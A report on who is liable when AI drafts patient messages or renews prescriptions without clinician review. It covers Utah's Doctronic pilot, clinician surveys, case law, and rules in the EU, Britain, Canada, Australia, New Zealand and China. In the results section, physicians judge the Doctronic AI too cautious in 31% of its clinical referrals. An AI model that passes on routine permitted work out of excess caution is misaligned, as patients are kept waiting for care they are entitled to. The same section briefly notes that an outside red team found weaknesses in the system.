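No mock-jury experiment on AI-drafted replies seems to exist. A good one would keep the injury and the final message the same and vary where the message came from. Depending on the version, the doctor would have typed it herself, approved an AI draft unchanged, approved a nurse's draft unchanged, or deleted a correct warning from an AI draft. In half the versions, the access log would show that she had opened the medication list. Jurors would first decide whether she had met her duty of care, and then divide the fault among her, the hospital,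 the vendor and the patient.

With 150 people in each of the eight versions, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points between any two origins of the message, half the size of the effect in the brain-bleed case. A filmed trial would be much more realistic than text on a screen, and there is a precedent for one. For *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) filmed a realistic malpractice trial in eight versions, some with a doctor who used a scoring aid, and sent the DVDs to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service. In a trial about messages, the version with the nurse's draft may be the most useful, because it would show whether jurors object to the AI or to a doctor signing words she hardly read.

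## What changes when no clinician reads the answer first?

Every doctor in the mock-jury experiments had a chance to stop the mistake. Some newer services remove that chance by letting software answer a patient, or renew a prescription, before a clinician looks at the case. If the software is wrong, there is no reviewing clinician, the person the patient could most easily have held liable. American courts have barely begun to decide who is liable instead.

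### Epic's chatbot and visit agents

With Epic's drafting tool, a clinician sends the reply, but the company's newer chatbot, Ask Emmie, answers patients directly. An earlier version, Emmie, appeared in August 2025 and helped patients with appointments and bills. According to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Ask Emmie also answers health questions inside MyChart, using the patient's own record. HIT Consultant (2026) reported in March that Sutter Health was the first to go live with it. Patients in a live chat see each answer as soon as the software writes it, so no clinician reviews it first.

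The chatbot Emmie cut billing-related messages at Rush University Medical Center by 58%. We can infer little from this about how well a chatbot handles medical questions, because a wrong answer about a bill rarely injures anyone.

Epic also sells hospitals a platform called Agent Factory for building AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* says hospitals can adapt about 120 ready-made AI features or build their own agents. Diaz reports that the agents Epic is considering for routine visits would help health systems manage care and reduce delays in getting appointments. If hospitals configure such agents themselves, their staff may decide which symptoms make the agent call a clinician. An injured patient could then blame the hospital's settings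 as well as Epic's software.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has the best-documented plan for removing the clinician's review. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust a rule for one AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement of this kind with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The service opened in January 2026.

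Doctronic's software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including common blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list excludes warfarin but includes two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also includes ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding when taken with either of them.

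A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has new side effects, allergies or illnesses. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. If they don't, or if she asks for a human, it passes her to a Doctronic physician. The pharmacist learns that an AI issued the renewal and can also refer the case to a physician.

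Human review of the approved renewals shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In August 2026, Doctronic's Utah pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving each prescription renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot had nonetheless become famous as software that prescribes by itself. The same article describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the complete review in the agreement.

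Other companies have followed Doctronic. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. State officials asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals, according to the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*.

### What Utah waived and what it kept

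Utah's licensing division agreed not to treat the renewals as unlicensed practice, so long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if that is her only part in it and she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor could therefore be named on a prescription she has never seen without risking her licence in Utah.

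The agreement preserves every legal remedy of anyone the software harms, and it requires Doctronic to cover the two state agencies' losses from any claims. So the named doctor is no longer accountable to her regulator for these renewals, but a patient could still try to sue her. The agreement doesn't rule out her having to pay damages over a prescription she was excused from reviewing, though that would be an odd result.

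The agreement requires Doctronic to have enough "financial resources" to run the service, but it does not require insurance. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Anderson, of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that the policy might be a sign that technology companies are accepting some shared liability. Its value to a patient depends on whether it covers renewals that no doctor reviewed, and whether its limit is high enough to pay for the harm from a stroke.

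Doctronic's terms of service, however, said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the other two for prescription renewals, because Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgment. The slides for the medical board later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

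### The first results

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the cases from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician agreed with about 655 of them. The physician wanted more information on the other 65. A second physician reviewed those and thought about two thirds were fine as they stood, which left roughly 22 that neither approved. The AI referred the remaining 280 requests to a human. Physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the clinical referrals.

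According to Utah's slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That may be true, but the reported 97% approval rate is generous. It counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, and the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

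According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's software, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement names agreement rates as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Under Legion's rule, 91% agreement would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted.

About three months in, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Disagreements between the software and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results are encouraging, but physicians were still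 catching mistakes in advance, and rare harms could easily go unseen in so few patients. If one renewal in 500 caused serious harm, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 renewals.

The monthly samples in the third phase would also miss rare errors. Suppose ten dangerous renewals go out in a month. A random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample about a 35% chance. Sampling is a reasonable way to notice that the software has become worse in general, but it helps any of those ten patients only if a reviewer sees their case in time.

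The case for the pilot rests on a comparison with how patients get refills now. The May memorandum says that a covering clinician often works through refill requests in a queue and gives each one little attention. Pharmacists in most states can already supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. A patient without a regular doctor may wait weeks for an appointment and run out of pills. These are fair points, but the office's early update contained no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about the service's convenience, range of languages and round-the-clock hours.

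The memorandum also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, whereas the AI has only a dispensing record and her typed answers. Laboratory results and notes matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. For a patient who gets warfarin from another hospital, a national dispensing record may be better than her own clinic's medication list, but it won't show ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket or a fall in her kidney function.

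The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video visit, without making either compulsory. For apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding and about drugs such as ibuprofen before each refill, and send any "yes" answer to a physician. It also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, removed from the list. According to the slides, one drug has been removed, but its name isn't given.

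### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had no say in the pilot and complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first phase, but it did not address the board's worry about what comes later. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

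The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, made a more specific objection in a letter to the board's chair. It argued that a high rate of agreement between an AI and its reviewers does not show that the AI is safe to use without them. The experiments on automation bias support this, because some of the agreement may come from physicians who accepted what the software recommended. A stronger test would have physicians decide some requests before seeing the AI's answer.

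### What would clinicians accept?

Few clinicians seem to want software to prescribe alone, even for simple refills. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians with the authority to prescribe whether they supported AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Three quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

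| Type of prescription | Support, simpler patients | Support, complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| Any new prescription | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Of the respondents, 86% used AI in their work, so they were not hostile to it in general. But most came from a single university hospital system and volunteered through email lists, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

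LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI prescriber should hand a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, so that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Of the clinicians, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism. Most opposed AI prescribing in every category of drug, however, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds would permit it with one. They also rated an AI with badly calibrated confidence at 2.06 on a five-point safety scale, lower than one that never referred a case. Perhaps they feared that a clinician would be less vigilant, expecting the software to refer any case it couldn't handle.

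The clinicians wanted different information in a referral depending on why the AI was uncertain. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted to see the options side by side. When the AI had data on too few similar patients, that share fell to 36.9%, and 46.9% preferred to see the clinical data without a recommendation. An AI that drafts replies to patients could likewise write no draft when it has data on too few similar patients.

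The survey then described a patient who has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI prescribed. Respondents scored the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. On average, they held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals, whether or not the AI had referred the case. The gap was smallest when the AI was unsure and asked the clinician, who agreed with it. However, the average for individuals understates the clinician's score because it includes the patient, whom respondents blamed least.

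Some written comments were blunter. One clinician would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes, and called it "just another source of liability with limited improvement in patient care". Another thought providers who take on the liability should be paid for it. The physicians at Irvine had accepted responsibility for drafts because they could read and change them, so these clinicians may be applying the same principle to software that acts before they can read or change its answers. The survey results fit that interpretation fairly well, but in the scenarios where the AI shared its confidence, the clinician also reviewed the case. Either difference could explain why she seemed more responsible.

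### Whose duty of care is it?

A hospital would struggle to argue that its duty of care to a patient ends when she asks its chatbot a question. A company with no doctors in the conversation could more easily argue that it sells information, that no doctor–patient relationship exists, and that the user accepted terms saying so.

American courts can still find a duty when a company takes on a service that people rely on for their safety. They may also refuse to enforce the company's terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a patient's release of a hospital from liability for negligence, because people who need care are in no position to bargain. A company that decides whether someone gets her blood pressure pills is in a position similar to the hospital's. The state office behind Utah's memorandum expects Doctronic to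 assume a duty of care, but its expectation doesn't bind a judge. Mello, whose reviews of the case law found few decisions, told Marketplace that courts haven't settled the company's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

The closest legal decision involves an airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused him the discount and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable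 care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A hospital that blamed its own chatbot would deserve the same answer. But the decision doesn't bind American courts, or even other courts in British Columbia. It was also a much easier case than a medical one, because the airline's written policy showed that the chatbot was wrong, and the loss was the difference between two fares. *Moffatt* would help a patient establish that the chatbot's words were the hospital's, but little else, so she would still need experts to help her prove negligence.

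### Is the software practising medicine?

States allow only licensed people to practise medicine, and advising a patient about her own drugs looks much more like practice than publishing a general article about them. Utah's waiver avoids the licensing question for the prescription renewals it covers. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). A company elsewhere that let software renew prescriptions without a waiver would risk an enforcement action. In many states, a licensing violation alone wouldn't win an injured patient's lawsuit, because she would still have to prove negligence.

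Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and a bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner. Slides from Utah describe a possible licence that would involve training evaluated by the federal drug agency, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. A regulator might hesitate to suspend such a licence because doing so could stop a whole state's prescription renewals at once, whereas a suspended doctor's patients can see her colleagues.

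Some states have passed laws restricting how AI can be presented to patients. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies from using words or design that imply the AI's advice comes from a licensed human, and the state's professional boards can enforce it. An Oregon law passed in 2025 bars software from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". A clinic that signed an unreviewed AI reply with a doctor's name would clearly risk breaking California's law. The phrase "AI doctor" is a harder case because it includes a protected title but also makes clear that the adviser isn't human.

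### When does it become a medical device?

Software is more likely to count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, when no clinician reviews its output. A 2016 federal law exempts some software that advises professionals, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations. When a program advises a patient directly or issues a prescription without a clinician's review, there is no professional to make that check. *The Clinician's Veto* notes that FDA guidance from January 2026 puts autonomous agents under the agency's authority, and that the agency has not cleared any AI prescribing service. Software that only books appointments or explains a bill would normally fall outside that authority.

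Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah can't waive federal law, which still applies under its agreement, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's legal footing therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, and the agency's position could change under new leadership or after a serious injury.

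Classifying the software as a medical device could help or hurt an injured patient. If the company sold it without FDA approval, her lawyer could use that against the company. But approval can block some injury claims, so the best-tested software might also be the hardest to sue over.

### Answering for an answer she never saw

A supervising doctor is not automatically liable for every answer the software gives. The patient would have to show that the doctor herself was careless, for example by agreeing to oversee a service she knew to be unsafe or by ignoring a run of bad answers in the monthly sample. A doctor who is the named supervisor for thousands of renewals but reviews none of them may have trouble showing that she supervised them. Under a waiver like Utah's, she could argue that the state had approved the arrangement, but that might not persuade a jury.

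The pharmacist's position also changes, because in the later phases of the Utah pilot the pharmacist would be the first human professional to see most of the AI's renewals. Doctronic's proposal describes pharmacists as "an additional layer of clinical oversight", and they already have a duty to look for obvious dangers in a prescription. But if other clinicians no longer review most renewals first, a pharmacist with a long queue could become the new liability sink.

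Suppose the warfarin patient had asked a hospital chatbot about the antibiotic, and it had told her the two drugs were safe together. No doctor would have reviewed the reply, so she could not claim that a doctor had reviewed it carelessly or that the hospital was vicariously liable for that doctor. To hold the hospital liable, she would have to show that it was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring the chatbot, or persuade a court to treat the chatbot's words as the hospital's own. The developer would be easier to hold liable. With no clinician between it and the patient, it could hardly invoke the learned intermediary doctrine or rely, as HeartWise did in Alabama, on a licence that left the final decision to doctors. Her argument that the software needed an automatic interaction check would also be stronger, because nobody else would be checking. She would probably have a good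 case, but it would need experts in both software and medicine, and a lawyer might not think it worth bringing for an injury less serious than a bleeding ulcer.

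## How do other countries assign responsibility?

In the United States, the warfarin patient would find it harder to sue the software's developer than to sue her doctor. The European Union is about to make suing the developer much easier. Britain hasn't done so, but its National Health Service (NHS) pays compensation for its staff's negligence, so she would rarely need to sue the doctor personally. Regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and China all expect a clinician to answer for the medical decisions in a message, even if AI drafted it. These four countries differ mainly in who compensates the patient and what she has to prove.

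### Europe treats software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, like the 1985 law it replaces, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, such as a language model, can be liable too. If either company is outside the EU, as Epic and OpenAI are, the patient can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

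A hospital that builds a drafting tool for its own use can also become a manufacturer, and public funding doesn't exempt it. A hospital that only customises a vendor's prompts is in a better position, because changes the vendor authorises remain within the vendor's control under the directive. The vendor could therefore be liable for an instruction that made the drafts unsafe.

The directive doesn't cover information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper's health column. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

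A developer could argue that the false sentence about the antibiotic is information too. The patient could answer that she is complaining about a program that ran on her record and ignored the warfarin in it. She seems to have the better argument, because the directive is meant to cover damage that software causes "through its execution". Courts have not yet decided whether that includes damage from words a person reads and acts on.

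### Would a bad draft be a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts, since the hospital bought the tool on the understanding that a doctor would check them. This is the developer's best argument, because a court must consider the product's intended purpose and how its maker presented it.

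But a court must also consider foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse. The directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A doctor who approves a draft after 12 seconds has arguably lapsed in the same way. Since Biro's simulation, a developer could hardly call that unforeseeable. A notice that drafts may contain errors wouldn't settle the matter, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

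Unlike in most American states, the patient wouldn't have to identify a safer design, though an automatic interaction check would still be a good example to offer. She couldn't win just by showing that a newer model would have written a better reply. The developer could escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but that defence looks hopeless for a drug interaction that has been in textbooks for decades.

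If she proves a defect, the doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes her, though the developer may try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. A licence like HeartWise's in Alabama, which left final decisions to the doctors, can't limit the developer's liability to her either. Her own carelessness could reduce her compensation, for example if she had ignored a pharmacist's warning.

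### Help with the evidence

The patient must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the developer to present technical material in a form she can understand, while protecting trade secrets. This would change more for patients in countries where they have had little access to a company's files than for patients in the United States, where courts already allow wide disclosure.

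The directive also tells courts to presume some facts in her favour:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective, and this harm is typical of the defect | That the defect caused the harm |
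| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and her case is likely | A defect, causation or both |

The last row is the most important for AI. The patient could rely on it without having to explain how the model works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a normal clotting test from her admission.

### Who is ready for 9 December?

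According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to put them into national law by then. Germany's new law covers apps, other software and AI from that date (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will be late. Five days before the deadline, its government had not yet sent its bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law, so an Austrian patient might not be able to use the new rules against a developer straight away.

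Older tools stay under the 1985 law, which left unclear whether software was a product. A major update can bring an older tool under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification, which usually means that it changes the product in a way the developer hadn't foreseen and makes it more dangerous. A new model that made the drafts safer might therefore leave the tool under the old law. Under the new rules, a developer can't escape liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect.

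The directive deals only with defective products. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on someone's fault, such as a hospital's careless use of software. It would have let courts presume in some cases that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against the doctor and the hospital therefore still depend on each country's own law.

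### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, doesn't compensate patients, but it could help them prove that a product was defective. If a developer breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety rules, such as by not building in the required logs, a court could presume a defect. The EU has postponed the strictest rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems, through an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical devices belong to the second group.

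A tool that only drafts replies isn't on the stand-alone list of high-risk uses, although a tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first would be. A drafting tool is more likely to count as high-risk by being a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Under the EU's device rules, software usually needs that approval if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A draft about an antibiotic seems to fit that description, unlike one about parking. Classification depends heavily on the purpose the developer declares, so developers have a reason to describe their tools as clerical.

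### The NHS pays for its staff

Suppose the warfarin patient's doctor worked at an NHS hospital in England. The defendant would be the NHS body that runs the hospital, usually a trust. NHS Resolution, which runs the NHS's indemnity schemes, would handle the claim. The doctor might have to give evidence, but she wouldn't need her own insurer to pay the damages. A state scheme has also covered general practitioners' NHS work since 2019.

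In September 2026, NHS Resolution published guidance on claims involving AI, confirming that its indemnity schemes cover care in which staff use AI, including pilot projects. The schemes still apply if an employee uses AI in an unapproved way while treating NHS patients, but they don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution thinks patients are "far more likely" to pursue the NHS than the developer. It advises NHS bodies to make sure their contracts let them recover the money paid on claims, and warns that bodies that agree to carry the risk themselves could take on additional liability.

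An NHS trust also can't blame the software for a failure of care. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on AI that is influential but doesn't bind courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a trust using AI diagnostic tools keeps a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning that it remains answerable for their care whoever or whatever carries out the work. The same reasoning would help a patient misinformed by an NHS chatbot.

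She would still have to show that the care fell below a reasonable standard. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did, and whether that support withstands logical analysis. Such a body would be very unlikely to defend approving an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin without looking at her medicines. The taskforce adds that a professional may be negligent for using a tool they don't understand well enough, or for refusing to use an effective one.

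Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what prompt they gave it and why they agreed with its answer. That makes sense for a doctor who consults a chatbot about a difficult diagnosis, but it is harder for a doctor with an inbox full of AI-drafted replies, who didn't write the prompts and may never have seen them.

### When the British doctor was careful

The patient's position is much weaker if the doctor did nothing wrong. Suppose the doctor had opened the record, but the software had wrongly shown that the patient took no blood thinner. If relying on the record was reasonable, the negligence claim against her fails. The patient could turn to the developer, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is poorly suited to software that isn't part of a physical product. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, but a chatbot used by a clinician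 might not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

She could still argue that the trust had been careless in choosing or testing the software, or that the developer had been negligent, but both claims would need expensive evidence. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, said the gap leaves the NHS and its staff "unfairly exposed" to claims, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The society has an interest, because it helps doctors with claims that a developer might otherwise pay, but its point about the law is sound. The gap may be worse for patients than for doctors, since a patient whose careful doctor successfully defends the claim could end up with nothing. The society also tells doctors to be cautious about contracts in which they agree to indemnify an AI supplier.

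### What British regulators ask of clinicians

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the GMC also expects the developers, employers and doctors who create, test and update a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. This division is fairer than that of the American medical boards' federation, which calls the physician "ultimately responsible". But the GMC can't discipline a software company, so it can enforce only the doctors' part.

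The GMC asks doctors to discuss the use of AI with patients, including its uncertainties, and to report safety incidents involving software. Few complaints about AI have reached the regulators. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had received five when Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported on them, and one had led to a full investigation.

NHS England's guidance on generative AI mainly concerns AI scribes, also called ambient scribes. An earlier edition of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* told NHS bodies that they might still be liable for claims arising from these tools, and that clear contracts could reduce the cost. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the medicines regulator, says users remain responsible for approving what the software writes. The letter also asks hospital boards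 to consider automation bias and to secure contractual rights to deal with new risks when the vendor changes the model.

The letter confirms that some scribes that only summarise a conversation or draft correspondence for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The regulator treats scribes as devices if they are meant to support diagnosis or treatment. A vendor of portal drafts would have a weak case for comparing its product to the exempt scribes, because a draft about an antibiotic gives new medical advice, while a scribe's letter only records a visit.

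The medicines regulator also set up a commission on AI in health care. Its members agreed early on that unclear liability was holding back adoption, according to minutes from the National AI Commission. The final report, published on 10 September, proposes a "shared-responsibility model" for manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). Contracts would set out each party's duties, so that front-line staff don't carry the whole burden once a tool is in use (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The commission also wants the health department to work with health bodies across the UK on giving patients redress for poor care involving AI. These are recommendations, and the government has yet to respond.

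### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Most Canadian doctors are independent contractors, even when they work in hospitals, so a hospital usually isn't vicariously liable for them. A patient would normally sue the doctor, and the Canadian Medical Protective Association would defend the doctor and pay any damages. Canada has no liability law specific to AI. Mostafapour and colleagues note that its courts may continue to focus on clinicians and hospitals, which could leave them responsible for the software's failures. Outside Quebec, a patient who sued the developer would generally have to prove that it was careless.

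The provincial colleges that license doctors have focused on AI scribes, and several require the patient's informed consent. Doctors who called the association's helpline also asked whether AI drafts stored outside the record system were part of the medical record, and whether doctors had to hand them over on request. The answer could decide a case about a portal reply, because a discarded draft may be the only proof of what the software wrote.

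Ahpra, the agency that registers health professionals in Australia, issued the guidance *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* in 2024. Under this guidance, practitioners remain responsible for the care they provide and must apply their own judgment to anything an AI produces. Ahpra also tells them to check that their indemnity insurance covers the tools they use.

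Australian consumer law counts computer software as goods and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by goods with a safety defect. British law doesn't clearly give patients the same protection against defective software. An Australian court might still treat a cloud-based drafting tool as a service, in which case these rules wouldn't apply.

New Zealand's doctors have similar duties. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* holds them responsible for all their clinical decisions and requires consent to AI in some situations. But compensation comes from a public fund, the Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries caused by treatment regardless of fault. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensatory damages. If the fund accepted that the doctor's advice had caused the bleed, it wouldn't matter who had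 written the message. However, an answer from a chatbot that no health professional supervised might not count as treatment.

### China keeps AI from taking the doctor's place

China licenses "internet hospitals", which treat patients online, mostly for follow-up care of common and chronic illnesses. The government's 2022 *Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial)* forbid AI software from replacing a doctor in treating patients. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and the rules prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Doctronic's service in Utah would therefore be illegal in China.

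The rules don't mention drafts of ordinary messages. A doctor could probably use one if she made the medical decision herself, but an unreviewed answer about the antibiotic would look very much like AI replacing the doctor. Internet hospitals must keep the text of online consultations for at least three years, which should help patients prove what they were told.

Under China's Civil Code, a hospital, including an internet hospital, pays if it or its staff were at fault. A patient would therefore normally sue the hospital, not the oncologists who feared liability for chatbots. Courts must also presume fault when a hospital has broken the rules on medical care. If an internet hospital broke them by letting AI issue a prescription, the patient could use that presumption and would mainly have to prove that the prescription had harmed her. If a defective medical device caused the harm, she could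 claim from either the maker or the hospital, but an AI drafting tool may not count as a medical device.

### Where the patient's route differs most

The United States differs most from the other countries when the software was wrong but everyone at the hospital was careful. An American patient's claim would then depend on whether her state's courts treat software as a product, while a patient in the EU could bring a claim against the developer under the new directive. In New Zealand, the public fund would probably pay. The United States differs less when the doctor was careless, because an employer or insurer pays in most of these countries.

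| Place | Who usually pays first | Who can be pursued afterwards | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The hospital or the doctor's insurer, or the developer if the patient sues it directly | Developer, model supplier or importer | Meet the national standard of care |
| England (NHS) | The NHS | Developer, mainly through the supply contract | Check the output and use her own judgment |
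| Canada | The doctor's defence association | Developer, usually only if it was careless | Review the text and get consent where her college requires it |
| Australia | The doctor's insurer or the public hospital | Developer, if the software counts as defective goods | Apply her own judgment and check her insurance |
| New Zealand | The public accident fund | Usually nobody | Take responsibility for every clinical decision |
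| China | The hospital | Maker, if the tool is a defective medical device | Treat the patient and write prescriptions personally |

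## Who should bear the cost of AI's mistakes?

American legislators could change who pays when an AI-drafted reply harms a patient. Doctors, hospitals and developers each have good arguments that someone else should pay more. An injured patient cares more about proving her claim and collecting the money than about which of them pays.

### What the doctors' association wants

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The patient would claim against the manufacturer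 or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the tool, instead of suing the doctor for malpractice. The AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

Indemnification clauses could undo much of this. Suppose the warfarin patient won $400,000 from the developer, and the developer's contract required its customers to reimburse it for such claims. The doctor's practice would then owe the developer $400,000. A large hospital might negotiate that clause away, but a practice with three doctors would probably have to accept it or do without the software.

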